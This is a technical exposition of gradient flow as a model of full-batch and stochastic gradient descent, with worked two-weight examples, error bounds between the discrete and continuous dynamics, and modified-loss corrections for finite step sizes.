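# Gradient flow as a model of gradient descent, and expansions of the training loss in the initialization scale

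## The two approximations: small steps and small initial weights

Gradient descent is the basic algorithm for training neural networks. It adjusts a large set of numbers in the network, called weights, to lower the training loss. This loss measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers on a set of examples. Each step moves the weights a short distance in the direction in which the loss falls fastest. Most practical training uses a random batch of examples for each step, but theory usually begins with the full-batch version, which uses all the examples every time.

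Even that version is hard to analyse, because the weights multiply one another inside the network and each move changes the effect of the next. Two simplifications make the problem tractable. One replaces the sequence of moves with continuous motion, which turns training into a differential equation called gradient flow. The other assumes that the weights start very close to zero, where the loss has a much simpler form. Both are idealizations, since real training takes steps of finite length from weights of finite size.

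### From steps to a flow

Write θ for the list of all the weights and L(θ) for the loss. One step of gradient descent is

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η∇L(θₖ),

where ∇L is the gradient, the list of slopes of the loss in each weight, and η is the step size (practitioners say "learning rate"). Gradient flow is the differential equation

dθ/dt = −∇L(θ),

in which the weights move at a velocity equal to minus the gradient. To connect the two, take a point θ(t) on the flow and ask where it will be a short time η later. A first-order Taylor expansion gives

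θ(t + η) ≈ θ(t) + η dθ/dt = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t)),

and the right-hand side is a gradient descent step. Gradient descent is therefore Euler's method, the most basic numerical scheme for solving a differential equation, applied to gradient flow. Elkabetz and Cohen (2021), in *Continuous vs. Discrete Optimization of Deep Neural Networks*, build their whole comparison of the two on this identity.

It also determines how steps convert to time, with k steps corresponding to flow time t = kη. For example, 1,000 steps at η = 0.01 and 10,000 steps at η = 0.001 both cover t = 10. Papers differ in their units of time. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) measures time in iterations, and its equations include a constant τ = 1/η. Setting τ = 1 recovers the convention above.

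### Curvature, saddles and homogeneity

The Taylor expansion drops a term of order η² at each step. How these small errors evolve depends on how the gradient of the loss changes across weight space, which is described by the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Each eigenvector of the Hessian is a direction in weight space, and its eigenvalue is the curvature in that direction, positive where the loss bends upward and negative where it bends downward. The largest eigenvalue is called the sharpness.

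The loss ½λx², with a single weight x and curvature λ, shows why sharpness matters. A gradient descent step multiplies x by 1 − ηλ, while the flow over the same time multiplies it by e^(−ηλ). At ηλ = 0.1 the two factors are 0.900 and 0.905, close enough for most purposes. At ηλ = 1.5 they are −0.5 and 0.22, so x changes sign at every step of descent but keeps its sign under the flow. When λ exceeds 2/η, descent diverges, although the flow still converges. The sharpness climbs toward this threshold in the full-batch training runs of *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021).

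A saddle is a point where the gradient is zero but the loss can still fall in some direction. It is strict if the Hessian there has a negative eigenvalue. Wendin and Altafini (2025), in *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks*, stress that some saddles are not strict. At these, the Hessian has no negative eigenvalue, and a direction of descent can be found only from higher derivatives. The flow can slow so much near such points that someone watching the loss might stop training too early.

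A function of the weights is homogeneous of degree L if multiplying all the weights by a positive number c multiplies the function by cᴸ. (L here is not the loss.) For example, the product ab has degree 2, since (ca)(cb) = c²ab. The output of an L-layer network is homogeneous of degree L in its weights if the network has no bias terms and its activation functions are homogeneous of degree 1, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Shrinking the initial weights of such a deep network therefore shrinks its initial output by a much larger factor than the weights.

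### Two weights, solved exactly

Almost everything so far appears in a loss with two weights,

L(a, b) = ½(1 − ab)².

This is a network with one input, one hidden unit, one output and no activation function, trained to make the product ab equal to 1. Saxe and colleagues studied deep linear networks, which are ordinary layered networks without activation functions. They showed that, from suitable starting weights, the training of a two-layer linear network splits into independent pairs of numbers. Each pair obeys the equations below, with its own target strength s in place of 1.

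Differentiating the loss gives the flow

da/dt = b(1 − ab), db/dt = a(1 − ab).

At a = b = 0 both velocities vanish, so zero is a critical point. The Hessian has b² and a² on the diagonal and 2ab − 1 off the diagonal, so at zero its diagonal entries are 0 and its off-diagonal entries are −1. Its eigenvalues there are −1, along (1, 1), and +1, along (1, −1), so zero is a strict saddle. The loss falls if the two weights grow with the same sign and rises if they grow with opposite signs.

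Now start both weights at the same small value α, the initialization scale. The two equations are mirror images, so a and b stay equal; call their common value w. Then

dw/dt = w(1 − w²).

Substituting a = b = w into the loss before differentiating gives twice this velocity, because one variable then stands for two weights. The one-variable loss that gives the correct velocity is ¼(1 − w²)². *The Map Behind the Flow* (Hofmann, 2026) uses this form to analyze gradient descent on the same problem.

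To solve the equation, set u = w², which is also the product ab. Then du/dt = 2u(1 − u), the logistic equation familiar from population growth, and its solution is

w² = 1/(1 + (1/α² − 1)e^(−2t)).

The product reaches one half when (1/α² − 1)e^(−2t) = 1, which gives t = ½ ln(1/α² − 1). For small α, this is very nearly ln(1/α). For α = 0.01, t ≈ 4.6, and the exact solution is as follows.

| Flow time t | Steps at η = 0.01 | Product ab | Loss |
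| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 200 | 0.005 | 0.495 |
| 3 | 300 | 0.039 | 0.462 |
| 4 | 400 | 0.23 | 0.297 |
| 4.6 | 460 | 0.50 | 0.126 |
| 5 | 500 | 0.69 | 0.049 |
| 6 | 600 | 0.94 | 0.002 |

The loss falls by less than 8% in the first three units of time, then by more than four fifths of its starting value over the next two. The loss curve looks like a plateau followed by a sudden drop, but the weights change the whole time. Early on, w grows by a factor of about e per unit of time, from 0.01 to roughly 0.2 by t = 3. This growth barely changes the loss because the loss depends on w², which is still small.

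Changing α moves the drop without changing its shape, since the formula depends on α only through the time at which the product passes one half. Reducing the initial weights a hundredfold, from α = 0.01 to α = 0.0001, gives a cleaner plateau and only doubles the wait, from 4.6 to 9.2. The wait is also logarithmic in bigger models and with finite steps. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026), a study of the late, abrupt jump in accuracy known as grokking, derives a logarithmic plateau time for gradient flow and finds the same scaling in gradient descent with a step size of 0.5.

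On the line a = b, the Hessian's eigenvalues are 3w² − 1 along the direction of travel and 1 − w² across it. The sharpness, which is the larger of the two, therefore starts near 1, falls to one half when the product ab reaches one half, and rises to 2 at the minimum a = b = 1. Gradient descent can settle there only if 2 is below 2/η, so the step size must be less than 1. The curvature along the direction of travel is negative until the product reaches one third, so small differences between gradient descent and gradient flow grow for most of the plateau.

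Saxe and colleagues trained a linear network with 32 hidden units from small random weights, on 32 input patterns with a thousand target features each, and compared its learning with the logistic curves. The curves fit well even though random weights do not satisfy the conditions for an exact solution. A network with a tanh activation function followed similar curves, though Saxe and colleagues thought this similarity probably depended on the task.

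### A quantity that the flow conserves

Equal starting weights are a special choice. For unequal ones there is a second exact result. Along the flow,

d(a² − b²)/dt = 2ab(1 − ab) − 2ab(1 − ab) = 0,

so a² − b² never changes, and each trajectory stays on the hyperbola on which it began. Saxe and colleagues trace this to a symmetry: multiplying a by some factor and dividing b by the same factor leaves the loss alone, and by Noether's theorem, which in physics links symmetries to conservation laws, a continuous symmetry of this kind comes with a conserved quantity.

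This lets one predict where training will end without following it. Setting c = a² − b², Wendin and Altafini combine the hyperbola with the condition ab = 1 and get a² = ½(c + √(c² + 4)) at the end point. Take a = 0.02 and b = 0.01, a start with one weight twice the other. Then c = 0.0003, and the flow ends at a ≈ 1.00008 and b ≈ 0.99992. Small weights can only differ by small amounts, so any start near zero ends up almost balanced, which is the main excuse for studying a = b. (The exception is a start with b exactly equal to −a. The flow then runs straight into the saddle at zero and stays there.)

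Gradient descent follows the conservation law only approximately. Hofmann shows that, for the two-weight loss, each step multiplies a² − b² by exactly 1 − η²(1 − ab)². On the plateau ab is close to zero, so each step removes about a fraction η² of the imbalance, and after k steps about e^(−η²k) = e^(−ηt) of it remains. At t = 4.6, the imbalance has shrunk by less than 5% with a step size of 0.01, but by over a third with a step size of 0.1. *Transformative or Conservative?* (2025) gives a general bound of the same form for networks trained with stochastic gradient descent, the variant that uses random batches. If the gradients stay bounded, the error in a conserved quantity grows at most in proportion to η²k.

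### Why theorists accept both idealizations

Gradient flow is appealing mostly because it has conserved quantities and exact solutions. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists conserved quantities similar to a² − b² for ReLU units, normalization layers and transformer attention, each of which follows from a symmetry of the architecture. But as Elkabetz and Cohen point out, a continuous path has no step count, so gradient flow alone can't be used to determine how much computation a run will need.

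Researchers disagree about how much else gradient flow leaves out. Simon and colleagues describe a common working belief, which they call the Discretization Hypothesis, that practical networks are noisy, finite approximations to some ideal limit, and that the finite step size may be one of the sources of error. They acknowledge that it has never been proved or even made precise. Hofmann takes nearly the opposite view, that the step size helps determine which solution training finds. The shrinking imbalance is a mild example. The effect Hofmann describes is a correction to the flow when steps are very small, but something the flow does not contain at all when they are large.

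Small initial weights simplify the gradient flow equations. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, show how this works for two-layer linear networks. Each layer's velocity contains the network's remaining error. When the weights are of size α, the network's output is only of size α², so the error is nearly constant and the equations become linear. For the two-weight loss, this means replacing 1 − w² with 1, which gives dw/dt = w, with solution w = αe^t. The paper also finds plateaus and drops in convolutional, ReLU and simplified attention networks, so this regime is of interest beyond linear models.

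Choosing small initial weights also means choosing which kind of training to study. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) describes the other extreme, the lazy regime, in which a large output scale lets the loss fall while the weights hardly move, so the network stays close to its initial linearization (its first-order Taylor expansion in the weights). From a = 10 and b = 0, for instance, the flow fits the target by moving b to about 0.1 and a by only 0.0005, with no plateau. Large initial weights lead to lazy training only if the initial output stays bounded. From a = b = 10, the output starts at 100, and the weights have to move far to fit the target.

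### Two separate questions

Making α smaller does not make gradient descent follow gradient flow more closely. *Awakening of the Buddha* (2026), a study of plateaus in a small nonlinear network, notes of its own theorem that, at a fixed step size, some discretization error remains once the weights have grown, however small they were at the start. Anyone applying the approximations to a particular run has to check each one separately.

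The small-step approximation requires η to be small enough that gradient descent stays near the flow. In the two-weight example with α = 0.01 and η = 0.1, the flow reaches the halfway point after the equivalent of 46 steps, and gradient descent reaches it on step 48.

Whether α is small enough depends on the time span of interest. At t = 3, the simplified solution αe^t gives w = 0.201, close to the exact 0.197, but at t = 4.6 it gives 0.995 when the exact value is 0.705.

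## Bounding the distance between gradient descent and gradient flow

How small the step size η must be depends on how far apart gradient descent and gradient flow are allowed to drift, and over how long a run. Gradient descent is Euler's method applied to gradient flow, so a standard bound from numerical analysis applies. It combines the error made in each step with the growth or decay of that error afterwards.

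### The error of a single step

Start gradient descent and gradient flow at the same point θ, and write g for the gradient there and H for the Hessian. Descent moves to θ − ηg. To find where the flow goes, take the Taylor expansion one term further than before. The velocity is −g, and the acceleration is the rate at which −g changes as the weights move, which by the chain rule is −H(−g) = Hg. After time η the flow is therefore at

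θ − ηg + ½η²Hg + terms of order η³,

and the two positions differ by about ½η²Hg. This is the local error. It vanishes on a straight slope, however steep, and is large where the gradient points along a direction of high curvature. On the loss ½x², with x = 1 and η = 0.1, the formula gives 0.0050, and the true difference is 0.0048.

The factor η² depends on the gradient changing at a bounded rate. *A New Complexity Result for Strongly Convex Optimization* (2025) covers rougher losses, where moving a short distance d can change the gradient by up to a constant times dᵖ, with p between 0 and 1. The local error is then of order η^(1+p). For p = ½, reducing the step size by a factor of 100 reduces the local error by a factor of 1,000 instead of 10,000.

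### How the errors accumulate

Gradient descent takes t/η steps to reach flow time t. If the local errors just added up, the total would be of order (t/η)η² = ηt, and halving the step size would halve the gap. *SGD in Multiclass Logistic Regression* (2026) proves a bound of this kind for a convex loss, meaning one with no negative curvature. If β is the largest curvature and η is at most 1/β, a gradient descent step never moves two points further apart, so old errors cannot grow. The gradient in that problem has length at most 1, so each step adds at most ½βη², and the gap at time t is at most ½βηt. Even this bound grows with t, so it becomes useless for long enough runs. *On discretisation drift and smoothness regularisation in neural network training* (2023) makes the same point about more accurate flows, whose errors also add up with the number of steps.

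On a non-convex loss, old errors can grow. Let eₖ be the flow's position minus gradient descent's after k steps. As long as eₖ is small, the gradients at the two positions differ by about Heₖ, which gives

eₖ₊₁ ≈ (I − ηH)eₖ + ½η²Hg,

where I is the identity matrix. Along a direction with curvature λ, each step multiplies the old error by 1 − ηλ. Positive curvature shrinks it (as long as λ is below 2/η), and negative curvature makes it grow.

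The losses ½x² and −½x² show both cases. Start each at x = 1 with η = 0.1.

| Curvature | Flow time t | Gradient descent | Gradient flow | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +1 | 1 | 0.349 | 0.368 | 0.019 |
| +1 | 2 | 0.122 | 0.135 | 0.014 |
| +1 | 5 | 0.0052 | 0.0067 | 0.0016 |
| −1 | 1 | 2.59 | 2.72 | 0.12 |
| −1 | 2 | 6.73 | 7.39 | 0.66 |
| −1 | 5 | 117 | 148 | 31 |

At t = 5 the gap under negative curvature is about 20,000 times the gap under positive curvature, although the relative errors are similar (21% and 24%). The theorems below bound the absolute gap, so their bounds are much larger when the curvature is negative. In one dimension these bounds partly overstate the discrepancy, because gradient descent reaches the same point a few steps later.

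*Toward Equation of Motion for Deep Neural Networks* (Miyagawa, 2022) leaves out the growth of old errors and writes the total error as the plain sum of ½η²Hg along the path. This is correct to leading order for a fixed number of steps as η shrinks. Over a fixed flow time, however, the number of steps grows like 1/η, and the omitted term is of the same order as the one kept. For the two quadratics at t = 5, the plain sum gives gaps of 0.052 and 7.0, while the true gaps are 0.0016 and 31.

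### The exponential bound

In 2021, Elkabetz and Cohen gave the first formal bound on the accumulated gap between gradient descent and gradient flow for deep networks. They applied the Fundamental Theorem, a standard result about Euler's method, to gradient descent.

Let D be the distance between the two paths at time t. Two nearby points that both follow the flow separate at a relative rate of at most minus the smallest Hessian eigenvalue between them. Call an upper bound on this rate m(t). Gradient descent also makes a fresh error, because it holds its gradient fixed for a whole step while the position changes. If the curvature is at most β in absolute value and the gradient has length at most G, the velocity is wrong by at most βGη. Together these give

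dD/dt ≤ m(t)D + βGη,

and if both paths start at the same point,

D(t) ≤ βGη ∫₀ᵗ exp(∫ₛᵗ m(u)du) ds.

The inner exponential is the factor by which an error made at time s can grow by time t. To keep D below a chosen distance r up to time T, it is enough that, for every t up to T,

η < r / (βG ∫₀ᵗ exp(∫ₛᵗ m(u)du) ds).

The constants β and G need to hold only within distance r of the flow's path. High positive curvature affects the condition through β and tightens it proportionally, whereas negative curvature affects it through the exponent.

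If m is a constant that holds everywhere, the integral can be done by hand, and there are three cases.

| Loss | Value of m | Sufficient step size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strongly convex (every curvature at least μ > 0) | −μ | η < rμ/(βG) |
| Convex | 0 | η < r/(βGT) |
| Non-convex | m > 0 | η < rm/(βG(e^(mT) − 1)) |

For a non-negative loss with initial value L₀, one can take G = √(2βL₀) + βr. On a strongly convex loss, a single step size then works for a run of any length. On a convex loss, doubling the length of the run halves the allowed step size. On a non-convex loss with m = 1, increasing T from 5 to 10 reduces the allowed step size by a factor of about 150.

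The exponential is sometimes unavoidable. Elkabetz and Cohen construct a loss whose curvature is at first −a in one coordinate and −a/2 in another. Gradient descent and gradient flow grow by slightly different factors in the two coordinates, so they leave this region in slightly different directions. In the next region the curvature is −a in both coordinates, so the paths are straight lines and the distance between them grows like e^(at). Unless η is of order e^(−aT), no iterate of gradient descent comes within r of the flow's position at time T, so the two differ in more than timing.

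Later papers have used conditions of this type unchanged. *Implicit regularization in AI meets generalized hardness of approximation in optimization* (2023) studies diagonal linear networks, which are linear models whose coefficients are powers of individual weights. Its proof that gradient descent follows the flow up to time t requires a step size below a constant times e^(−Ct), where C is another constant.

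The constants are often too loose to use, even in one dimension. For the quadratic with curvature −1, a step size of 0.1 produces a gap of 31 at t = 5. To guarantee a gap that small, the condition above requires η below about 0.0012, which is roughly 85 times smaller. Much of the looseness comes from using one value of G for the whole run, when the gradient starts at 1 and ends near 148. The original theorem allows the velocity error to vary with time. With a time-varying error, it bounds the gap at η = 0.1 by 74, which is less than three times the actual gap.

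### Why deep networks can do better than the worst case

The exponent depends only on the curvature near the flow's path. In the two-weight example, the Hessian has an eigenvalue of −99 at a = b = 10, but the path from a = b = α never goes near that point. Along the path, the smallest eigenvalue is never below −1, and it is negative only until ab reaches 1/3.

The amplification can be computed exactly. While ab is below 1/3, m = 1 − 3w², where w is the common value of the two weights. The speed v = w(1 − w²) satisfies dv/dt = (1 − 3w²)v, so it grows at rate m, and the exponential of the integral of m is the current speed divided by the initial speed. The speed peaks at 0.385, so with α = 0.01, errors along the path grow by a factor of at most about 38, however long the run. A constant m = 1 would give a factor of 22,000 by t = 10. In an actual run with η = 0.1, the gap in each weight peaks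 at 0.069 around step 44 and is below 0.006 by step 60.

With three or more layers there is a further problem, because rescaling the layers against one another can make the curvature arbitrarily negative without changing what the network computes. Take the loss ½(1 − abc)², for example. With a = b = 0.01 and c = 100, the product abc is 0.01 and the smallest Hessian eigenvalue is about −97. With all three weights equal to 0.215, the product and the loss are almost the same, but the smallest eigenvalue is only about −0.42.

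Gradient flow from small weights avoids the unbalanced settings, because of the general form of the conservation law for a² − b². Cohen and Razin (2024), in *Lecture Notes on Linear Neural Networks*, give a short proof. Let Wⱼ be the weight matrix of layer j. In a linear network, the flow satisfies Wⱼ₊₁ᵀ(dWⱼ₊₁/dt) = (dWⱼ/dt)Wⱼᵀ. Adding the transpose of this equation to itself shows that

Wⱼ₊₁ᵀWⱼ₊₁ − WⱼWⱼᵀ

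never changes. From a small start, this difference therefore stays small while the weights grow. Neighbouring layers then have nearly the same singular values (the factors by which a matrix stretches its principal directions), and each of the n layers has size close to ‖W‖^(1/n), where W is the product of all the layers.

From this, Elkabetz and Cohen derive a lower bound on the curvature along the path. Write the loss as a function φ(W) of the product, and let d be the smaller of the input and output dimensions. If the layers are exactly balanced, so that the difference above is zero, then

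smallest eigenvalue of H ≥ −(n − 1)√d ‖∇φ(W)‖ ‖W‖^(1−2/n).

If the initialization is small but not exactly balanced, the bound has a correction term, which vanishes as α goes to zero when there are three or more layers. At the balanced point in the three-weight example, the bound is −2 × 0.99 × 0.215 = −0.43, almost equal to the true value. The bound is close to zero early in training because W is small, and near a perfect fit because ∇φ is small. For three equal weights, it never falls below −0.95.

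The paper proves a similar bound for ReLU networks, fully connected or convolutional. For fully connected networks, the bound depends on the remaining error on each example and on the size of the smallest layer. The ReLU bound holds only within a region of weight space where each unit stays either on or off for each example. This leaves a gap in the argument, because a real run passes through many such regions. A ReLU unit has a kink where its input crosses zero, and two points on opposite sides of the kink can have quite different gradients even when they are arbitrarily close, so no finite β holds across the kink. Elkabetz and Cohen knew of no version of the Fundamental Theorem that applies across kinks.

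They also suggest, but do not test, an explanation for why weight decay sometimes helps lower the training loss. Practitioners introduced this penalty on the squared size of the weights to prevent overfitting. It adds a positive constant to every Hessian eigenvalue, which lowers m and should keep gradient descent closer to the flow.

### A guarantee for gradient descent on deep linear networks

Given a bound on the curvature, a convergence proof for gradient flow becomes one for gradient descent. Elkabetz and Cohen do this for deep linear networks with a single output and squared loss. They assume whitened inputs (uncorrelated and of unit variance) and rescale the labels so that the best linear predictor has length 1. The layers start exactly balanced, and their initial product W₀ is non-zero with norm at most 0.2.

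They first show that the flow reaches any loss above the minimum in an explicit finite time, unless W₀ points exactly opposite to the best predictor. In doing so, they bound the integral of m by a term logarithmic in 1/‖W₀‖ plus a term proportional to rt. The distance r can be chosen small enough to limit the second term, so the amplification is only polynomial in 1/‖W₀‖, as in the two-weight example, where it is 0.385/α.

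Putting these estimates into the step-size condition gives the guarantee. If W₀ is within 90 degrees of the best predictor, gradient descent gets within q of the minimum loss, for q below 1, whenever

η ≤ ‖W₀‖⁵q / (n^(17/2) e^(7n+6) ln²(15n/(‖W₀‖q))).

Gradient descent needs smaller steps when it starts at a wider angle. With at least two inputs, a random start has probability zero of pointing in exactly the wrong direction, so the result holds almost surely. With one input, this bad case has positive probability. It includes the start b = −a in the two-weight example, which leads to the saddle. The start also doesn't have to be exactly balanced. The Fundamental Theorem allows the two paths to start at different points, so one can compare gradient descent from a nearly balanced start with gradient flow from a nearby balanced point.

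This proof of convergence from near zero was new, but it is useless for choosing a step size. For three layers, ‖W₀‖ = 0.2 and q = 0.01, the formula gives η ≤ 5 × 10⁻²⁴. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, an update of that size would leave a weight of ordinary size unchanged. The required number of steps also grows exponentially with depth. Some of this growth may be unavoidable, since Ohad Shamir showed in 2019 that networks with one unit per layer need exponentially many steps under mild conditions.

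Instead of bounding the distance, one can redo the flow's proof directly for discrete steps, as Cohen and Razin note. *Convergence of gradient descent for learning linear neural networks* (2021) does this, using the flow's conserved balance as a guide. Direct proofs can give better rates. In one by Arora and colleagues (2019), the number of steps needed is only polynomial in depth, but gradient descent has to start close enough to a minimum that saddles don't affect it. The distance bound gives weaker constants, but it extends any result about the flow's path, including how it gets past the saddle at zero, to gradient descent.

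### What the experiments measured

Elkabetz and Cohen also tested whether ordinary step sizes keep gradient descent near gradient flow. They trained a linear network and a ReLU network, each with two hidden layers of 50 units, to classify 1,000 handwritten digits from MNIST. They minimized the cross-entropy loss with full-batch gradient descent, starting from a standard small random initialization. The reference run used step size η = 0.001. They repeated it with step sizes 2, 5, 10 and 20 times smaller and compared the runs at equal flow times.

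The loss curves barely changed, and the distance between the runs in weight space was small compared with how far each had moved from its starting point. Two small convolutional networks gave similar results, including one with max pooling and bias terms, which the theory does not cover.

All of these runs approximate the flow. If the gap to the flow is proportional to η, as the small-step analysis predicts, the run with steps 20 times smaller has a twentieth of the reference run's error, so the distance between the two runs is about 95% of the reference run's distance to the flow. The comparison is therefore a fair measurement of that distance, but it covers only small networks, an easy task and one fairly small reference step size.

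Miyagawa tried larger steps on the full MNIST training set of 60,000 images. The network had three linear layers, a smooth activation function in place of ReLU, and batch normalization with fixed statistics. A run of gradient descent at η = 0.00001 approximated the flow. At η = 0.01 the gap stayed within about 1% of the size of the weights, and most of it arose in the first 100 steps. At η = 0.1 the gap blew up. The plain sum of local errors tracked the measured gap fairly well at η = 0.01, despite the term it omits. This may be because there was little negative curvature along this run, though Miyagawa did not measure it.

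At small step sizes, gradient flow therefore approximates gradient descent far better than the bounds guarantee. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) find in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* that most of the discrepancy between gradient descent and gradient flow in deep learning arises at the edge of stability, the phase in which the sharpness hovers near 2/η. *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) adds that η → 0 is the wrong limit for studying that phase.

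### Minibatch noise

Everything so far assumes full-batch gradients. In stochastic gradient descent, each gradient is the full gradient plus noise, so each step's local error is of order η instead of η². Adding the sizes of these errors over t/η steps gives a total that does not shrink with η.

The noise needs a separate argument. If the batch gradient is correct on average, the noise in different steps is uncorrelated, so it partly cancels and only its variances add. With noise of standard deviation σ in each gradient, one step contributes variance η²σ², and t/η steps contribute ηtσ². The accumulated noise is typically about σ√(ηt), which goes to zero with η for fixed t. *Gradient Descent on Infinitely Wide Neural Networks* (2021) relies on this limit, in which, under suitable conditions, stochastic gradient descent leads to the same differential equation as the full-batch version. If each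 step uses a fresh example, that equation is the gradient flow of the expected loss on unseen data, so the limit applies to test loss as well as training loss.

Convergence is slower than for full-batch descent, since cutting η by a factor of 100 reduces the noise only tenfold. Negative curvature amplifies this noise exponentially, as it does any other error. For convex losses, *Mini-batch descent in semiflows* (2024) bounds the distance between the full flow and a flow that switches from one random batch to another, and the bound has no factor that grows exponentially with time.

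When the time t is fixed, the estimate σ√(ηt) goes to zero with the step size η. But over a run of length t = 1/η, it equals σ for every step size, and the noise no longer averages out.

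## Correcting gradient flow for a finite step size

When the gap between gradient descent and gradient flow is too large to ignore, one option is to change the right-hand side of the differential equation. Numerical analysts call this backward error analysis. They look for an equation that a numerical method follows more closely than the original one. For gradient descent, this gives a modified flow, which is gradient flow with added terms in η.

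### The first correction

Start with a flow whose extra terms are unknown,

dθ/dt = −g + ηf₁ + η²f₂ + …,

where g is the gradient and f₁, f₂ and so on are functions of the weights. Now follow its solution for a time η, the equivalent of one step:

θ(η) = θ + ηθ′ + ½η²θ″ + terms of order η³.

The velocity θ′ is −g + ηf₁ to the accuracy needed here. The acceleration θ″ is Hg plus terms of order η, where H is the Hessian, just as for the uncorrected flow. Substituting both gives

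θ(η) = θ − ηg + η²(f₁ + ½Hg) + terms of order η³.

A gradient descent step moves θ to θ − ηg, with no η² term, so the bracket must be zero and f₁ = −½Hg. Repeating the expansion up to η³ with this f₁ gives f₂, and each later term follows in the same way.

By the chain rule, ∇‖g‖² = 2Hg. The first correction is therefore −¼∇‖g‖², and the corrected equation is gradient flow on the modified loss

L + (η/4)‖∇L‖².

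The error in one step is now of order η³, so over a fixed flow time the gap is of order η² instead of η. To make the gap 100 times smaller, η has to be 100 times smaller under gradient flow but only 10 times smaller under the modified flow.

In the two-weight example with a = b = w, the modified flow is

dw/dt = w(1 − w²)(1 + ½η(3w² − 1)).

Since 3w² − 1 is the curvature along the path, the correction slows the escape from the saddle and speeds up the approach to the minimum. With α = 0.01 and η = 0.1, gradient flow reaches the halfway point after the equivalent of 46.1 steps and the modified flow after 47.9. Gradient descent passes it between steps 47 and 48. At step 44, gradient flow differs from gradient descent by 0.069 in each weight, and the modified flow differs by 0.004.

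The next term is f₂ = −⅓H²g − (1/12)∇³L[g, g], where ∇³L[g, g] is the third derivative of the loss applied twice to the gradient. With more than one weight, f₂ is generally not the gradient of any function, which Cattaneo and Shigida (2025) note in a more general setting in *Modified Loss of Momentum Gradient Descent*. So gradient descent can usually be described as gradient flow on a modified loss only up to the first correction.

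### A preference for small gradients

Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, interpret the added term as an implicit penalty on large gradients. The penalty is zero wherever the gradient is zero, so the modified loss has the same global minima as the original. Local minima of the original loss also remain local minima of the modified loss, so the penalty does not help descent escape them. It does change the path descent takes and, if the minima form a continuous curve, which minimum descent reaches.

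Their own example is the two-weight loss with an arbitrary data point. For the version used here, ‖∇L‖² = 2(a² + b²)L, so the modified loss is

L(1 + ½η(a² + b²)).

At a minimum of the loss, a² + b² is also the sharpness, so the penalty pushes toward the flattest minima, a = b = 1 and a = b = −1. Along the modified flow, the imbalance a² − b² decays at the rate η(1 − ab)², which agrees to leading order with Hofmann's exact factor of 1 − η²(1 − ab)² per step. The effect can be small. From a = 2 and b = 0 with η = 0.1, gradient flow ends with a² + b² = 4.47, the modified flow with 4.44, and gradient descent with 4.42.

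To look for the same preference in real networks, Barrett and Dherin trained five-layer ReLU networks on MNIST, with 50 to 1,600 units per layer and step sizes from 0.0005 to 0.5. They compared each network at the point in training where its test accuracy was highest. Networks trained with larger step sizes had smaller gradients and better test accuracy, but this is a correlation, and a larger step size changes more than the penalty. Larger networks also had smaller gradients, as Barrett and Dherin had predicted. That prediction is less convincing, because it relies on writing the penalty as an average over the weights times a coefficient proportional to the number of weights, and that number cancels when the two are multiplied.

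In a further experiment they added the penalty to the loss explicitly, which raised the test accuracy of a ResNet-18 image classifier on CIFAR-10 by more than 12%. Penalizing gradients can evidently help, but this experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit of large steps in ordinary training comes from the implicit penalty.

*On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021) extends the procedure to random batches. The position after one pass through the data, averaged over the order of the batches, stays close to gradient flow on a modified loss, which is L plus η/4 times the mean squared norm of the batch gradients. That mean equals ‖∇L‖² plus the variance of the batch gradients, so the modified loss also penalizes disagreement between batches.

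### Where the series breaks down

The loss ½λx² has an exact answer to compare with. Gradient descent multiplies x by 1 − ηλ at each step, so a flow that matches it must have the exponential rate

ln(1 − ηλ)/η = −λ − ½ηλ² − ⅓η²λ³ − ….

Gradient flow uses the first term of this series, and the first correction adds the second. The table gives the factor by which each flow multiplies x over one step.

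| ηλ | Gradient descent | Gradient flow | With first correction | With first two corrections |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.900 | 0.905 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.607 | 0.535 | 0.513 |
| 0.9 | 0.100 | 0.407 | 0.271 | 0.213 |
| 1.5 | −0.500 | 0.223 | 0.072 | 0.024 |
| 1.9 | −0.900 | 0.150 | 0.025 | 0.003 |

At ηλ = 1, gradient descent reaches the minimum in a single step. A flow with a finite rate cannot do this, and the series becomes 1 + ½ + ⅓ + …, which diverges. Beyond this point, the corrections make the flow a worse model of gradient descent, because each one makes the flow converge faster while descent converges more slowly as ηλ rises toward 2.

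No correction terms could fix this while x stays real. When ηλ is between 1 and 2, gradient descent converges to zero but changes sign at every step. A continuous path through the same points would have to cross zero moving left and later moving right. This is impossible in a flow whose velocity depends only on position, because the velocity at zero has a single value.

For general losses, the full series usually diverges even for small η, so it is useful only when truncated. Barrett and Dherin cite a classical result that if the gradient is analytic (equal to its own Taylor series) and has length at most M within distance R of the start, then for η below a constant times R/M, some truncation stays exponentially close to gradient descent. ReLU networks violate the analyticity assumption at their kinks.

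### Complex exponents

Rosca, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *On a continuous time model of gradient descent dynamics and instability*, get past ηλ = 1 by letting the weights become complex numbers. From each order of the expansion they keep only the part built from the gradient and the Hessian, which is −ηᵖHᵖg/(p + 1) at order p. In an eigenvector direction with curvature λ, these parts add up to

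ln(1 − ηλ)/(ηλ)

times the gradient's component in that direction. Their principal flow uses the logarithm itself, which still has a value where the series diverges. When ηλ is above 1, that value is complex, since ln(1 − ηλ) = ln(ηλ − 1) + iπ. On the quadratic, the solution is then

x(t) = x(0)(ηλ − 1)^(t/η)(cos(πt/η) + i sin(πt/η)).

After k steps, t = kη, so the sine is zero and the cosine is (−1)ᵏ, and the flow matches gradient descent exactly. Between steps, the path spirals around zero in the complex plane without passing through it. The spiral shrinks when ηλ is below 2 and grows when ηλ is above 2, so the flow has the same stability limit as gradient descent.

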